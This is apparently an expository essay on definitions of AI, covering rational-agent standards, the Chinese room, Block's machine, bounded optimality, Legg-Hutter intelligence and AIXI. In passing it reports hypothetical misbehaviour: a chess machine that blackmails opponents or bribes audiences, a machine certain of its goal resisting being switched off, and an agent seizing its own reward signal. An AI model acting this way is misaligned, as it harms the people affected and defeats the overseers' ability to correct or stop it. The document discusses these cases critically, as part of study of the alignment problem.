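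Thinking rationally means drawing correct conclusions, and its history begins with Aristotle's patterns of valid argument. By 1965, programs could in principle solve any solvable problem stated in logical notation. Sweeney's example is CYC, a store of commonsense knowledge begun in 1984. By 1997, it held more than 1.5 million facts and rules of thumb, from which a program deduced further conclusions. Logic is hard to rely on because it requires knowledge that is certain, which people rarely have about politics or war. Probability theory removes much of this difficulty, but drawing correct conclusions does not by itself produce action.

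An agent acts rationally if it achieves the best outcome, or the best expected outcome when it is uncertain. Reasoning is only one way to do this. A person who touches a hot stove, for example, does better to pull away by reflex than to reason first. Researchers who take this approach borrow from statistics, economics and control theory, and study which design would best achieve a given goal in a given environment.

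### A chess program and a language model

Suppose someone applies all four standards to a chess program that works like Deep Blue and to a conversational language model.

The chess program does best at acting rationally, because it wins. It does worse at acting humanly as its play improves, because an opponent that never blunders is easy to recognize as a machine. If its programmers added the mistakes of an average club player, it might pass for a person at the board, but it still couldn't hold a conversation in Turing's game. It fails at thinking humanly because it examines millions of moves, while people examine a few promising ones. Its record on thinking rationally is mixed. Near the end of a game, it can follow every line to checkmate or a draw, so its choice of move follows from the rules. Earlier, it has to stop at a rough score, so its conclusion is only as good as the scoring formula.

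The language model does best at acting humanly. It has learned from a vast amount of human writing and can keep up a conversation on almost any subject. Finding out whether it thinks humanly would take experiments like Newell and Simon's. It may write out its reasoning much as a person would, but a researcher would still have to show that it takes steps in the same order as people and makes the same typical errors. To meet the standard of thinking rationally, it can produce a valid proof, but predicting the next token does not guarantee that each line follows from the one before, so somebody has to check the proof.

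Nobody can judge whether the language model acts rationally without deciding what its goal is. Its training rewarded it for predicting text, its user may want a true answer, and the company that runs it may want the user to come back. A reply that serves one of these goals can defeat another. This problem doesn't arise in chess, because the rules define winning.

### The Chinese room

The distinction between thought and behaviour matters only if a machine can have one without the other. *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, by the philosopher John Searle (1980), describes a case in which the behaviour is perfect but, he argues, there is no understanding.

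Searle's target was a set of programs by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. The story leaves out whether he ate it, but the program can answer no, as a human reader would, because it has stored general information about restaurants. Searle was attacking what he called "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally understands the story, and that the program explains how people understand it. He did not object to "weak AI", the view that such programs are useful tools for studying the mind.

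Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to send back, and he identifies the symbols only by their shapes. The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, and the symbols he returns answers, but he does not know this. Eventually the rules become so good that his answers cannot be told apart from a native speaker's. He does everything a computer running the program does without understanding a word of Chinese, so Searle concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

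The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system that includes the rules and the paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese even though he does not. Searle answered that if the man memorized the rules and did all the work in his head, he would contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese.

McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, compared the man who has memorized the rules to Mr. Hyde and the process he carries out to Dr. Jekyll. In McCarthy's view, Jekyll understands Chinese even though Hyde does not, provided the process meets certain other conditions for understanding. The philosopher Daniel Dennett complained in a 1982 letter to The New York Review of Books that Searle's remark about "bits of paper" showed he had misunderstood the systems reply. Searle had already considered a version with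 two subsystems in one man. He wrote that the English subsystem knows the story is about hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He thought the only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding was that its answers were right, and whether right answers are enough was the point in dispute.

Searle is right that the systems reply does not establish that the system understands. But his own answer, in which the man memorizes the room, assumes that if the man does not understand Chinese, nothing going on inside him can. That does not follow, because people's brains work out depth from two flat images, and hardly anyone could explain how. Searle's answer therefore leaves open whether the system understands.

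Searle took up five other replies:

- Put the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle replied that the man in the room would simply receive more symbols, without knowing that some came from a camera.
- Have the program simulate every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replied that a man could do the same by opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes, and neither he nor the pipes would understand Chinese.
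- Combine the system, the robot and the simulated brain. Searle agreed that people would credit such a robot with a mind, but only until they learned that a formal program explained its behaviour.
- We know that other people understand only from their behaviour, so we should judge computers in the same way. Searle replied that he was asking what understanding is, and how we detect it in others is a separate matter.
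- Engineers may one day build machines with whatever causal powers the brain has. Searle had no objection, since he thought brains were machines that think. He objected only that this gave up the claim that the right program is sufficient.

Searle's Chinese room argument supports definitions based on thought less than it first appears to. Searle wrote that no formal principles are sufficient for understanding, not just that two machines can give the same answers while following different ones. A program that matched human reasoning step by step, as Newell and Simon wanted, would therefore fail for the same reason as one that only gave the right answers. Because the argument is about understanding, anyone who defines intelligence as successful action can agree that the room understands nothing and still call it intelligent. Searle scorned McCarthy's remark that even thermostats can be said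 to have beliefs, because a science of the mind has to distinguish minds from thermostats, which a definition based on rational behaviour does not have to do.

### Block's machine

Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argued more directly that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it. He began by making the opposing view as strong as he could. As McCarthy also noted, the human judges in Turing's test may reject an intelligent machine or accept a stupid one. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and turning "you" into "I". His secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately.

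Block therefore dropped the judge. In his improved version, a system is intelligent in conversation if it has the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He wrote "capacity" because an intelligent system may be paralysed, or may decide it is better off seeming stupid. He also granted, for the sake of argument, that someone could define "sensible" without mentioning intelligence.

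This version survives the usual objections to defining mental states by behaviour. A good enough actor can show every sign of pain without feeling any, so pain behaviour does not prove pain. But pretending perfectly to be intelligent would seem to take intelligence.

Block's answer was a machine that works from a list. Suppose programmers write down every sensible conversation that fits within a fixed time, such as an hour. The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds all the conversations on the list that begin with A, picks one at random, and types its next sentence, B. When the interrogator replies with C, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and it continues this way until the time is up. The machine has the capacity to respond sensibly to anything, but according to Block it "has the intelligence of a toaster", since all the thinking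 took place when the programmers wrote the list.

Nobody could build this machine. With only 1,000 possible remarks at each of 40 turns, the list would contain 1,000^40, or 10^120, conversations, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. The definition still fails, because a definition of intelligence should also hold for imaginary cases. But the impossibility of such a list does help anyone who uses conversation as evidence, because a real machine that talks sensibly for an hour must be producing its replies in some other way. This applies to language models, though it does not show that their way of producing replies amounts to thinking.

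*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that this is because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. This is somewhat plausible, since a list of replies drawn up in advance could not give the right time or comment on this morning's news. But Block's definition requires only a sensible reply, and "I'm not wearing a watch" is one. A critic would need a stricter standard than sensible conversation to exclude the machine by its behaviour.

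Block's conclusion does not require a machine to think like a person. He imagined Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose minds work differently from ours. One species might reason directly in the sentences of its language, while the other first translates them into a more logical notation. Denying that the Martians are intelligent, he argued, would be "crude human chauvinism". His argument supports looking at thought as well as behaviour, but it does not favour a human standard over a rational one.

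### When mistakes count in a machine's favor

The human and rational standards conflict only where people make mistakes. One example is a problem that Sweeney borrows, with slight changes, from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A cab was involved in a hit-and-run at night in a city where 85% of cabs are Brown and 15% are Blue. A witness says the cab was Blue. In tests, the witness identified each color correctly 80% of the time. How likely is it that the cab was Blue?

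Potential jurors typically answered about 80%. The correct answer is 41%. Out of 100 cabs, 15 are Blue, and the witness would call 12 of them Blue. The other 85 are Brown, and the witness would mistakenly call 17 of those Blue. Of the 29 cabs that the witness would call Blue, only 12 really are:

P(Blue | witness says Blue) = (0.15 × 0.80) / (0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20) = 0.12 / 0.29 ≈ 0.41

A program that answers 41% meets the rational standard but fails as a model of jurors. Answering 80% is a mistake by the rational standard but correct by the human standard, much like the wrong sum given by Turing's imaginary player. A statistician would also answer 41%, so anyone who applies a human standard has to say which humans they mean.

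A rational answer can also turn out badly. Even if the police later prove that the cab was Blue, 41% was still the right estimate on the evidence. For this reason Russell and Norvig's second edition calls a system rational if it does the right thing "given what it knows". They add that people are imperfect, since not all of us are chess grandmasters, but they do not call people irrational in the sense of unstable or insane.

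### Russell and Norvig's own choice

Russell and Norvig prefer acting rationally because it is broader than thinking rationally and suits scientific work better than either human standard. It is broader because correct inference is only one way of doing the right thing. It suits scientific work because rationality has a precise mathematical definition, which theorists have developed in several forms, and researchers can often derive a design that provably meets it. They can do little of this when the goal is to imitate people. In their fourth edition, Russell and Norvig explain that the right thing for an agent to do depends on the objective people give it. They call this the "standard model" and find it in economics, statistics and control theory as well.

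Russell and Norvig then qualify the rational standard in two ways. Perfect rationality would take far too much computation in any complicated environment, so real agents have to act well enough in the time they have. The more serious problem is that the objective is hard to specify correctly. The designer of a self-driving car might tell it to get its passengers to their destination safely, but every journey carries some risk, and a car designed only for safety would stay in the garage. The problem arises even in chess if the machine can act beyond the board. Russell and Norvig imagine a machine that blackmails its opponent, or bribes the audience to rustle while the opponent is thinking. They see this behaviour as a logical result of making victory the machine's only objective, not as a lack of intelligence.

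They conclude that the standard model is inadequate, and that machines should pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those are. They report that a machine has a positive incentive to let people switch it off if and only if it is uncertain about the human objective. An uncertain machine can treat people's reaching for the switch as evidence that its plan is wrong, whereas a machine certain that its plan was what people wanted could only lose by letting them stop it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell calls this change "a more sensible definition of AI" and treats the standard model as the special case in which people have specified their objectives completely and correctly.

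This changes what AI researchers should aim for but leaves the account of intelligence mostly unchanged. The blackmailing chess machine is still intelligent by Russell and Norvig's standard, but the field should no longer try to build machines like it. The definition also refers to humans again, because success now depends on what people want, though the machine does not have to resemble them. Russell and Norvig admit that almost all of the technical material in the fourth edition still belongs to the standard model, because almost all past research does.

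### Sweeney's count

Sweeney wanted to know which of the four types researchers worked on. The bibliography of Russell and Norvig's 1995 edition contained 1,374 references to scientific work. She excluded 378 that came from other fields, such as psychology or logic, or that she could not find. She classified the remaining 996 by the machines they described, using the four types and her extra class for animal behaviour.

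Sweeney classed 987 of the 996 works (99%) under rational behaviour, but only 27 under human behaviour and 9 under animal behaviour. These figures add up to more than 996 because the classes overlap. She counted every model of human thinking as a model of human behaviour too, reasoning that we know human thinking only through what people do. She also counted every work on rational thinking under rational behaviour. A work could meet both a human and a rational standard, since people sometimes think and act rationally.

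The overlaps also explain why the paper gives two totals for rational thinking, 769 and 791. The difference is 22, which is the number of works that modelled human thinking, and all of them counted as rational thinking as well. Counting each work once gives this breakdown:

| Standards the work met | Works |
|---|---|
| Rational thinking, no human standard | 769 |
| Rational behaviour only | 192 |
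| Human thinking and rational thinking | 22 |
| Human behaviour and rational behaviour, but not thinking | 4 |
| Human behaviour only (ELIZA) | 1 |
| Animal behaviour only | 8 |
| Total | 996 |

About 96% of the works (961) met a rational standard but no human one. The share is this high partly because of how Sweeney defined the classes. A work counted as human only if it modelled people's reasoning or reproduced patterns in their behaviour, but it counted as rational if it merely aimed at the right answer, as nearly every engineer does. The rational class therefore included most works whose creators had no particular theory of rationality.

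Sweeney's example of work on human behaviour shows how fine the distinction between human and rational standards can be. She found so few such works in the bibliography that she used her own program, Scrub, which finds names, phone numbers and other identifying details in medical notes. Scrub imitates the way people scan a page without reading it all. But Sweeney reports its success as the share of identifiers it found, a measure that would suit a rational standard equally well. Scrub found 99 to 100%, compared with 30 to 60% for the leading techniques of the time.

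Another weakness is that Russell and Norvig favoured rational agents and chose the references themselves, so a count of those references may reflect their preferences more than the field. Sweeney acknowledged the problem and compared their bibliography with those of three of the eight textbooks, leaving out any work Russell and Norvig cited that was newer than the textbook being compared.

| Textbook | References in the book | Also in Russell and Norvig |
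|---|---|---|
| Bellman (1978) | 182 | 11 |
| Haugeland (1985) | 122 | 33 |
| Winston (1992) | 533 | 110 |

Winston's book came out only three years before Russell and Norvig's, yet about four fifths of its references do not appear in theirs. Sweeney found this disturbing and took it as a sign that the field had no generally accepted record of its own achievements. Some of the gap may arise because the books cite different papers about the same program, which Sweeney did not correct for. But if textbooks overlap so little, one bibliography is a poor sample of AI research. To check her result, she also classified Winston's references and works by authors whom both books cited. Some classes changed by 10 to 20%, but rational behaviour remained dominant, so Russell and Norvig's taste is less likely to explain the whole result. Another weakness remains, because one person sorted the references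 and reported no comparison with a second reader's classifications.

For her third survey, Sweeney looked up AI in ten general and computing reference works, including Webster's dictionary and a glossary from the US Department of Commerce. She classed six of the definitions as human thinking, three as human behaviour, and one, from the Hutchinson science dictionary, as rational thinking. But the Hutchinson definition refers to programs that perform actions "comparable with those of an intelligent human", which sounds like human behaviour. She also put a dictionary definition about simulating human thinking under behaviour. Moving the Hutchinson definition would strengthen her result, from nine human definitions to ten, but two doubtful decisions out of ten are a reason to want a second reader for the 996 works. Later researchers applied the same four types to larger sets of definitions.

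Sweeney concluded that outsiders expect human-like machines while researchers build something else, and that this mismatch makes progress hard to measure. The contrast holds for definitions that speak of imitating or simulating people. It is weaker for definitions like Kurzweil's, which use people only to identify the tasks, because a researcher can take on a human task and still want the machine to do it perfectly. Sweeney's own summary of the 996 works describes AI this way, as building machines that do "tasks typically done by humans" but do them ideally.

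## Formal definitions of intelligence as rational action

Russell and Norvig preferred "acting rationally" partly because theorists can state it mathematically. Most versions begin with expected utility. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is. To find the expected utility of an action a, one multiplies the utility U(s) of each possible outcome s by its probability given that action, and adds up the results:

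EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(s)

The rational action is the one with the highest expected payoff. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the example of a game in which someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and a player who correctly guesses the number of heads keeps both. If the coins are fair, guessing one head wins a dollar half the time, so it is worth 50 cents on average. Guessing none or two is worth only 25 cents. If each coin instead lands heads 80% of the time, the best guess is two heads, which is worth 64 cents. A player who does not know about the bias has to learn it from earlier tosses.

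The calculation works whatever the utilities are, so a player who wanted to lose money and guessed accordingly would be just as rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls this a minimal account of rationality because it sets aside the questions of which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable.

### Simon's bounded rationality

Real decision-makers have limited information and computation for working out expected utilities. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon proposed replacing the "global rationality" of economic theory with rational behaviour that people and other organisms could manage. His main device was the aspiration level, the boundary between satisfactory and unsatisfactory outcomes. A person selling a house might settle on $300,000 and take the first offer that reaches it. This strategy, called satisficing,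 spares the seller from estimating the probability of every possible later offer. The term "bounded rationality" first appeared in a 1957 collection of Simon's papers, according to Competition Policy International, which reprinted the 1955 article.

Satisficing describes many real decisions well, but it does not specify how high the aspiration level should be. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), note that theorists calculated the best level for certain problems. This work did not lead to a general account of how to design an agent, because it varied only the level and kept the design fixed. The name also lacks a precise definition, since it now covers a wide range of theories that depart from perfect rationality, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* points out.

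### Russell's four kinds of rationality

Russell and Subramanian distinguish four standards that a designer might aim for. A chess program playing against the clock shows how they differ.

- Perfect rationality means doing whatever has the highest expected utility at every moment, given what the agent has observed. No real machine can do this in chess, because finding the best move takes time.
- Calculative rationality means eventually producing the action that would have been best when the agent started thinking. A program that searched every line to the end of the game would do so, but it might take 10^50 times too long and lose on time.
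- Metalevel rationality means choosing the best combination of calculations and move. The statistician I. J. Good described something like it in 1971, as maximizing expected utility with the costs of deliberation included. But deciding which calculations to do also takes time, and is often harder than deciding on a move.
- Bounded optimality means running the program that does best, on average, out of all the programs the machine can run.

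The difference between the first and the last is clearest in symbols. Let f be an agent function, a rule that assigns an action to every sequence of percepts, and let V(f, **E**) be the average utility it achieves across a set of environments **E**. A perfectly rational agent has the function

f_opt = argmax over all f of V(f, **E**)

where "argmax" means whichever f makes V largest. Nothing guarantees that any machine can carry out this function. For bounded optimality, Russell and Subramanian fix a machine M and search only the set L_M of programs that run on it:

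l_opt = argmax over l in L_M of V(l, M, **E**)

A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2^(2^26) different programs. That number is finite, so at least one program must have the best average result at chess under tournament rules.

In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) said he had wanted a definition of intelligence that was guaranteed to have a solution. He thought a field devoted to building perfect utility maximizers would never make progress, since nobody can maximize utility even on a chessboard. He also argued that asking for the rational action makes no sense for a limited machine, because it amounts to asking what the machine should do when it cannot calculate what to do. Because designers control programs, he applied the standard of rationality to programs instead of actions.

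The best program depends on the environment as well as the machine. In one of Russell and Subramanian's examples, an agent has three decision procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the agent has exactly eight seconds, it should run the slowest procedure. If the deadline is instead equally likely to fall at any point in the next ten seconds, the slowest procedure finishes in time only 30% of the time, so its average quality is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The five-second procedure finishes half the time and averages 0.25, and no sequence of the three does better.

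Even when a best program is known to exist, finding it can be hard. Russell and Subramanian proved their designs optimal only for very simple agents, such as a model of a mail-sorting machine, and acknowledged that they could not yet identify the best chess program for an eight-megabyte PC. They therefore also defined a looser standard, which accepts a program if it would match the best one when run on a machine faster by some constant factor.

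Bounded optimality also provides no scale of intelligence. A thermostat may well run the best possible program for its tiny processor and its one task, but few people would call it intelligent. Russell and Subramanian partly avoid this problem because they define the field of AI rather than intelligence itself. They propose that AI is the study of bounded optimality, particularly for complex environments and reasonably powerful machines.

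The standard also brings human and rational definitions closer together. According to Russell, many researchers now reinterpret human mistakes as what a good program would be expected to produce on limited hardware. He adds that one can show this "if you make enough assumptions". This is a serious qualification, because researchers with enough freedom to choose the hardware limits and the environment could show almost any mistake to be optimal.

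### The Legg-Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter wanted to measure the intelligence of every possible agent on a single scale. They distilled psychologists' definitions into a verbal definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then expressed each part of it mathematically.

The agent, π, is a rule that takes the history so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. Its internal workings do not matter. The environment, μ, such as the coin game, is a rule that takes the same history and gives probabilities for the agent's next observation and reward. Legg and Hutter chose rewards because one cannot explain a goal to an agent that may not understand language, which is also why people train dogs with treats.

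"Ability to achieve" becomes V(π, μ), the total reward agent π can expect in environment μ. An endless series of rewards could add up to infinity, so later rewards are usually shrunk by a constant factor at each step. Legg and Hutter rejected this because it limits how far ahead an agent needs to look. With a factor of 0.95, the limit is about 20 steps, and whatever the factor, some tasks require looking further ahead. They instead considered only environments where the total reward never exceeds 1.

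Legg and Hutter took a "wide range of environments" to be E, the set of all computable environments that obey this limit. An environment can still involve chance, as long as a program can calculate the probabilities. E is infinite, so its members cannot all count equally, and they gave simpler ones more weight. They based this on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits and gives 58.

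To measure simplicity they used Kolmogorov complexity, K(μ), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies μ on some fixed computer, the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it in a loop. Most strings of random digits have no description much shorter than themselves. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so the weight is 2^(−K(μ)). The agent's universal intelligence, written Υ(π) with the Greek letter upsilon, is the weighted sum of its expected rewards:

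Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

Suppose that E contained just two environments, with complexities of 2 and 4, and that two agents earned the following rewards in them.

| Environment | Weight | Agent A's expected reward | Agent B's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, K = 2 | 2^(−2) = 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Complex, K = 4 | 2^(−4) = 1/16 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Υ | | 0.2125 | 0.1625 |

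A gets the higher score because the same reward counts four times as much in the simple environment as in the complex one. This is true even though B has the higher plain average, 0.7 against 0.5, and performs perfectly in the complex environment. In an environment of complexity 12, a reward would count for about a thousandth as much as in the simple one.

Deep Blue therefore scores very low. Chess is a fairly complex environment with a small weight, and the machine gets little reward anywhere else. Legg and Hutter place it below a very basic learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation, and occasionally tries something at random. This agrees with McDermott's complaint that Deep Blue lacked breadth. The measure also differs greatly from the ordinary meaning of intelligence, since most of the weight falls on tiny artificial environments that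 nobody would think of as tests of intelligence. Legg and Hutter did not know how well people would score. They thought some learning algorithms might compare well with people, because much of the human brain is specialized for human senses.

They were also willing to call Block's list machine intelligent if someone extended it from conversation to every kind of task. What mattered to them was that a machine worked, however wasteful its method. For the same reason they considered it "superfluous, or wrong" to put limits on computing resources into the definition, as Wang does. (*On the universal definition of intelligence*, from 2026, presents Wang as following Legg and Hutter on adaptation, but they were already quoting a version of Wang's definition from 1995.)

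### AIXI, the ideal agent

The agent with the highest possible score is called AIXI. Hutter introduced it in 2000, and the measure grew out of that work. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment μ as a hypothesis with weight 2^(−K(μ)). After each observation, it shifts weight towards the environments that predicted what happened. It then considers every possible future after each available action, averages the total reward over the remaining environments, and takes the action with the highest average. AIXI thus also maximizes expected utility, but it starts without knowing which environment it is in.

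No computer can run AIXI. To find K(μ) in general, one would have to know which shorter programs eventually produce an answer and which run forever, and no procedure can decide that for all programs. Even if every value of K were known, the number of possible futures would make the calculation infeasible. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved the stronger result that no program can even produce a series of guesses that always eventually settles on AIXI's choice. They also constructed a version that such guesses can reach if one accepts actions slightly worse than the best.

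Legg and Hutter thought a definition of intelligence could be sound even if nobody could test for it exactly, and compared it with the definition of randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it contains no regularity that a program could exploit. Nobody can check a sequence for every regularity, so in practice people run a set of statistical tests. But if those tests were the definition, a regular sequence constructed to pass them all would count as random. Legg and Hutter therefore thought it better to keep the definition and improve the tests. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness tried to do this for intelligence, which they acknowledged was not straightforward.

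The measure is still used as an ideal. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) places human-level AI and superintelligence on a continuum of Legg-Hutter scores that ends with AIXI, so neither needs a sharp threshold. It adds that a fair comparison between AIXI and a trained model would have to give AIXI the same training data, since AIXI would otherwise start with none of what the model had already learned.

### The choice of reference machine

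The length of the shortest program depends on the machine that runs it. Suppose the two environments in the toy case swap complexities on another reference machine. Agent A then scores 0.8/16 + 0.2/4 = 0.10, and agent B scores 0.4/16 + 1.0/4 = 0.275. Changing the machine alone makes B more intelligent than A under this definition.

Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change in this way. A universal machine can run another machine's programs if it first loads a compiler to translate them, so switching machines changes any complexity by at most a fixed number of bits. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple. A similar guarantee does hold for prediction, where switching machines adds only a limited number of mistakes.

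In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that no such guarantee exists for AIXI. They considered a reference machine with a very short program for a particular environment. This environment behaves like the ordinary mixture of possible worlds as long as the agent follows a certain policy, but gives no further reward once the agent deviates. Because the program is so short, AIXI assigns the environment a high initial probability and follows the policy. Its observations are then the same whether or not it is in that environment, so it never gathers evidence against being there. It deviates only if it expects almost no reward from following the policy. For example, if the policy is to predict one bit in three correctly, AIXI will follow it and do worse than if it guessed by tossing a coin.

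An AIXI built with one reference machine can score almost as low as possible when measured with another. Any computable policy, even doing nothing, scores close to the maximum with some reference machine. Leike and Hutter concluded that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

That conclusion is stronger than the proof supports. The machines in the proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural. The proofs do not show that two ordinary programming languages would disagree about any pair of agents someone might want to compare. They do show that the definition is incomplete until someone specifies which machines are natural, and attempts to do so have not gone well. Markus Müller tried to derive a stable set of weights for universal machines from how easily they can simulate one another, but no such set exists. Another suggestion is to require short compilers in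 both directions between a new machine and a trusted one. Someone must still choose the trusted machine, and the requirement may exclude fewer machines than one would hope. If the agent obeys whenever it expects a reward above 0.001, ten extra bits are enough to run the ordinary machine's programs on the threatening one. In the other direction, the compiler can be short if the policy is simple, as the policy of doing nothing is.

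Other researchers have tried to change the agent instead. AIXI performs badly with bad starting weights because it explores too little to correct them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that Thompson sampling can help. An agent using this method picks one environment at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts for a while as if that environment were the real one. But exploration is risky where mistakes are permanent. Leike and Hutter point out that one exploring agent, BayesExp, has to take actions that it calculates are very likely to have extremely bad outcomes. Exploration also doesn't fix the measure, because even the score of an agent that explores well depends on which reference machine the examiner picked.

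The comparison between intelligence and randomness also fails because of the reference machine. The choice of machine does not affect which infinite sequences count as random, because the fixed number of extra bits makes no difference over an infinite length, but those bits can reverse a ranking by intelligence.

### Assumptions about the world and about goals

For a fixed reference machine, Υ determines which of any two agents is more intelligent, even if nobody can calculate the answer. Because Υ measures only performance, it settles some disputes about words, including those over Deep Blue and the Chinese room.

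The ranking rests on several assumptions, the most important of which is Occam's razor. Some critics had argued that universal intelligence is impossible, because no method beats any other when all possible problems count equally. Legg and Hutter correctly answered that they give simpler environments more weight, but this means that much of the difference between the scores of clever and stupid agents comes from the preference for simplicity. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects their appeal to the razor, and a reader who agrees has little reason to accept the scores.

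Another assumption is that rewards should be averaged. An agent that always earns 0.5 and one that earns 0 or 1 depending on a coin toss have the same expected reward, so they get the same score, though most people would not want the second one flying a plane. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion as one of four challenges to expected utility, along with infinite value, goods that cannot be compared, and imprecise probabilities.

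None of these definitions explains where an agent's goals come from. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as external to both the agent and its environment, since it describes the problem the designer wants to solve. Legg and Hutter put the reward inside the environment, which works for chess but is odd for the real world, because the universe does not supply rewards. They acknowledge that a more accurate model would include a separate goal system that interprets what happens and rewards the agent. They do not put this system under the agent's control, because a perfect agent would then give itself the maximum reward forever, which they compare to taking drugs. But a real machine is part of the world it acts on and might find a way to reach its own reward signal. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines how AIXI goes wrong when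 the agent and its environment are not neatly separate.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows that a designer can give AIXI a utility function over whole histories of actions and observations instead of rewards. The function must be continuous, or there may be no best policy. Roughly, continuity means that two histories that agree for long enough have nearly the same utility. This condition concerns only the mathematical form of the goal, so it does not rule out badly chosen goals, such as the goal of winning by any means that led Russell and Norvig's imagined chess machine to use blackmail.

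## Wang's definition: adapting with too little knowledge and too few resources

Legg and Hutter left limits on time and memory out of their definition of intelligence. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, thinks these limits are the reason anything needs intelligence. Wang argues for this, largely by elimination, in the 2019 paper that distinguishes dictionary definitions from working definitions. Wang sorts existing definitions into five types, looks for their faults with Carnap's requirements in mind, and then offers a new definition that belongs to the fifth type.

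### Five ways to resemble a human mind

According to Wang, anyone who defines AI picks an aspect of the human mind that a computer must share. Wang compares a human H with a computer C by their percepts P, internal states S and actions A, and definitions of AI differ in what must match. In the table below, ≈ means "is similar to", and lowercase p and a stand for one percept and one action, such as a problem and its solution. The rule f turns one percept into one action, while F turns a whole history of percepts into a whole history of actions.

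| Type | What has to match | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Structure-AI | Input, internal states and output | P_C ≈ P_H, S_C ≈ S_H, A_C ≈ A_H |
| Behavior-AI | Input and output | P_C ≈ P_H, A_C ≈ A_H |
| Capability-AI | Solutions to particular problems | p_C ≈ p_H, a_C ≈ a_H |
| Function-AI | Abilities such as reasoning or learning | a_C = f_C(p_C), a_H = f_H(p_H), f_C ≈ f_H |
| Principle-AI | The relation between experience and behaviour | A_C = F_C(P_C), A_H = F_H(P_H), F_C ≈ F_H |

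Structure-AI includes projects that model the brain but not artificial neural networks, whose designers take inspiration from the brain without judging success by resemblance to it. Wang objects that this type is too human-centred and would rule out good designs because they are unlike the brain. If copying the brain were the only way to get intelligence, Wang would call AI an ill-conceived idea and rename the work brain modelling. Even an accurate copy might not behave like a person, because human behaviour also depends on having a human body and a human life.

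Behavior-AI, which includes the Turing test, has the same fault. Biology and culture shape human behavior, so an intelligent visitor from another planet would probably fail the test.

Capability-AI judges a system by the problems it can solve. Minsky's "hard problems" belong here, and so does Nilsson's "employment test", which measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Wang asks which problems need intelligence. If all of them do, AI is just another name for computing, a conclusion that Hayes and Ford accepted in 1995. If intelligence is needed only for problems that only people can solve, every success removes a problem from the field. This type also conflicts with common usage, since people seldom call trying every possible solution intelligent, however well it works.

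Most textbooks follow Function-AI, with separate chapters on functions such as searching, reasoning and learning. Wang thinks separating these abilities distorts them. Machine-learning researchers usually define learning as running an algorithm on training data to produce a model. This definition is exact and useful, but much narrower than what people do when they learn. Researchers on each function also make their own assumptions, so their programs are hard to combine into one system.

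In Principle-AI, researchers look for a single principle behind all of this, usually some form of rationality. Simon's, Russell's, Hutter's and Wang's theories are of this type. Critics have called the ambition "physics envy", because intelligence may be too varied for a neat explanation. Wang concedes that most people will remain unconvinced until somebody builds a system on such a principle and it is widely recognized as intelligent.

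Russell and Norvig's rational definitions need not mention people, whereas Wang's five types all describe some likeness to people, because Wang thinks a definition that doesn't fit an ordinary human being defines something other than intelligence. On this view, a rational definition also describes a likeness to people, but a very abstract one.

Wang denies that the five types are parts of one picture. The Chinese poet Su Shi wrote that Mount Lu looks like a range from one direction and a cliff from another. Both are views of the whole mountain, so nobody can assemble the mountain from them. Wang argues that each type of AI is likewise a view of the human mind, and that machines built to fit different views will differ. The goals are therefore distinct, but this does not mean they always conflict, and Wang says only that they often do. A complete artificial copy of a person, including body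 and upbringing, would satisfy all five conditions, though few AI researchers are trying to build one.

### The definition and its three requirements

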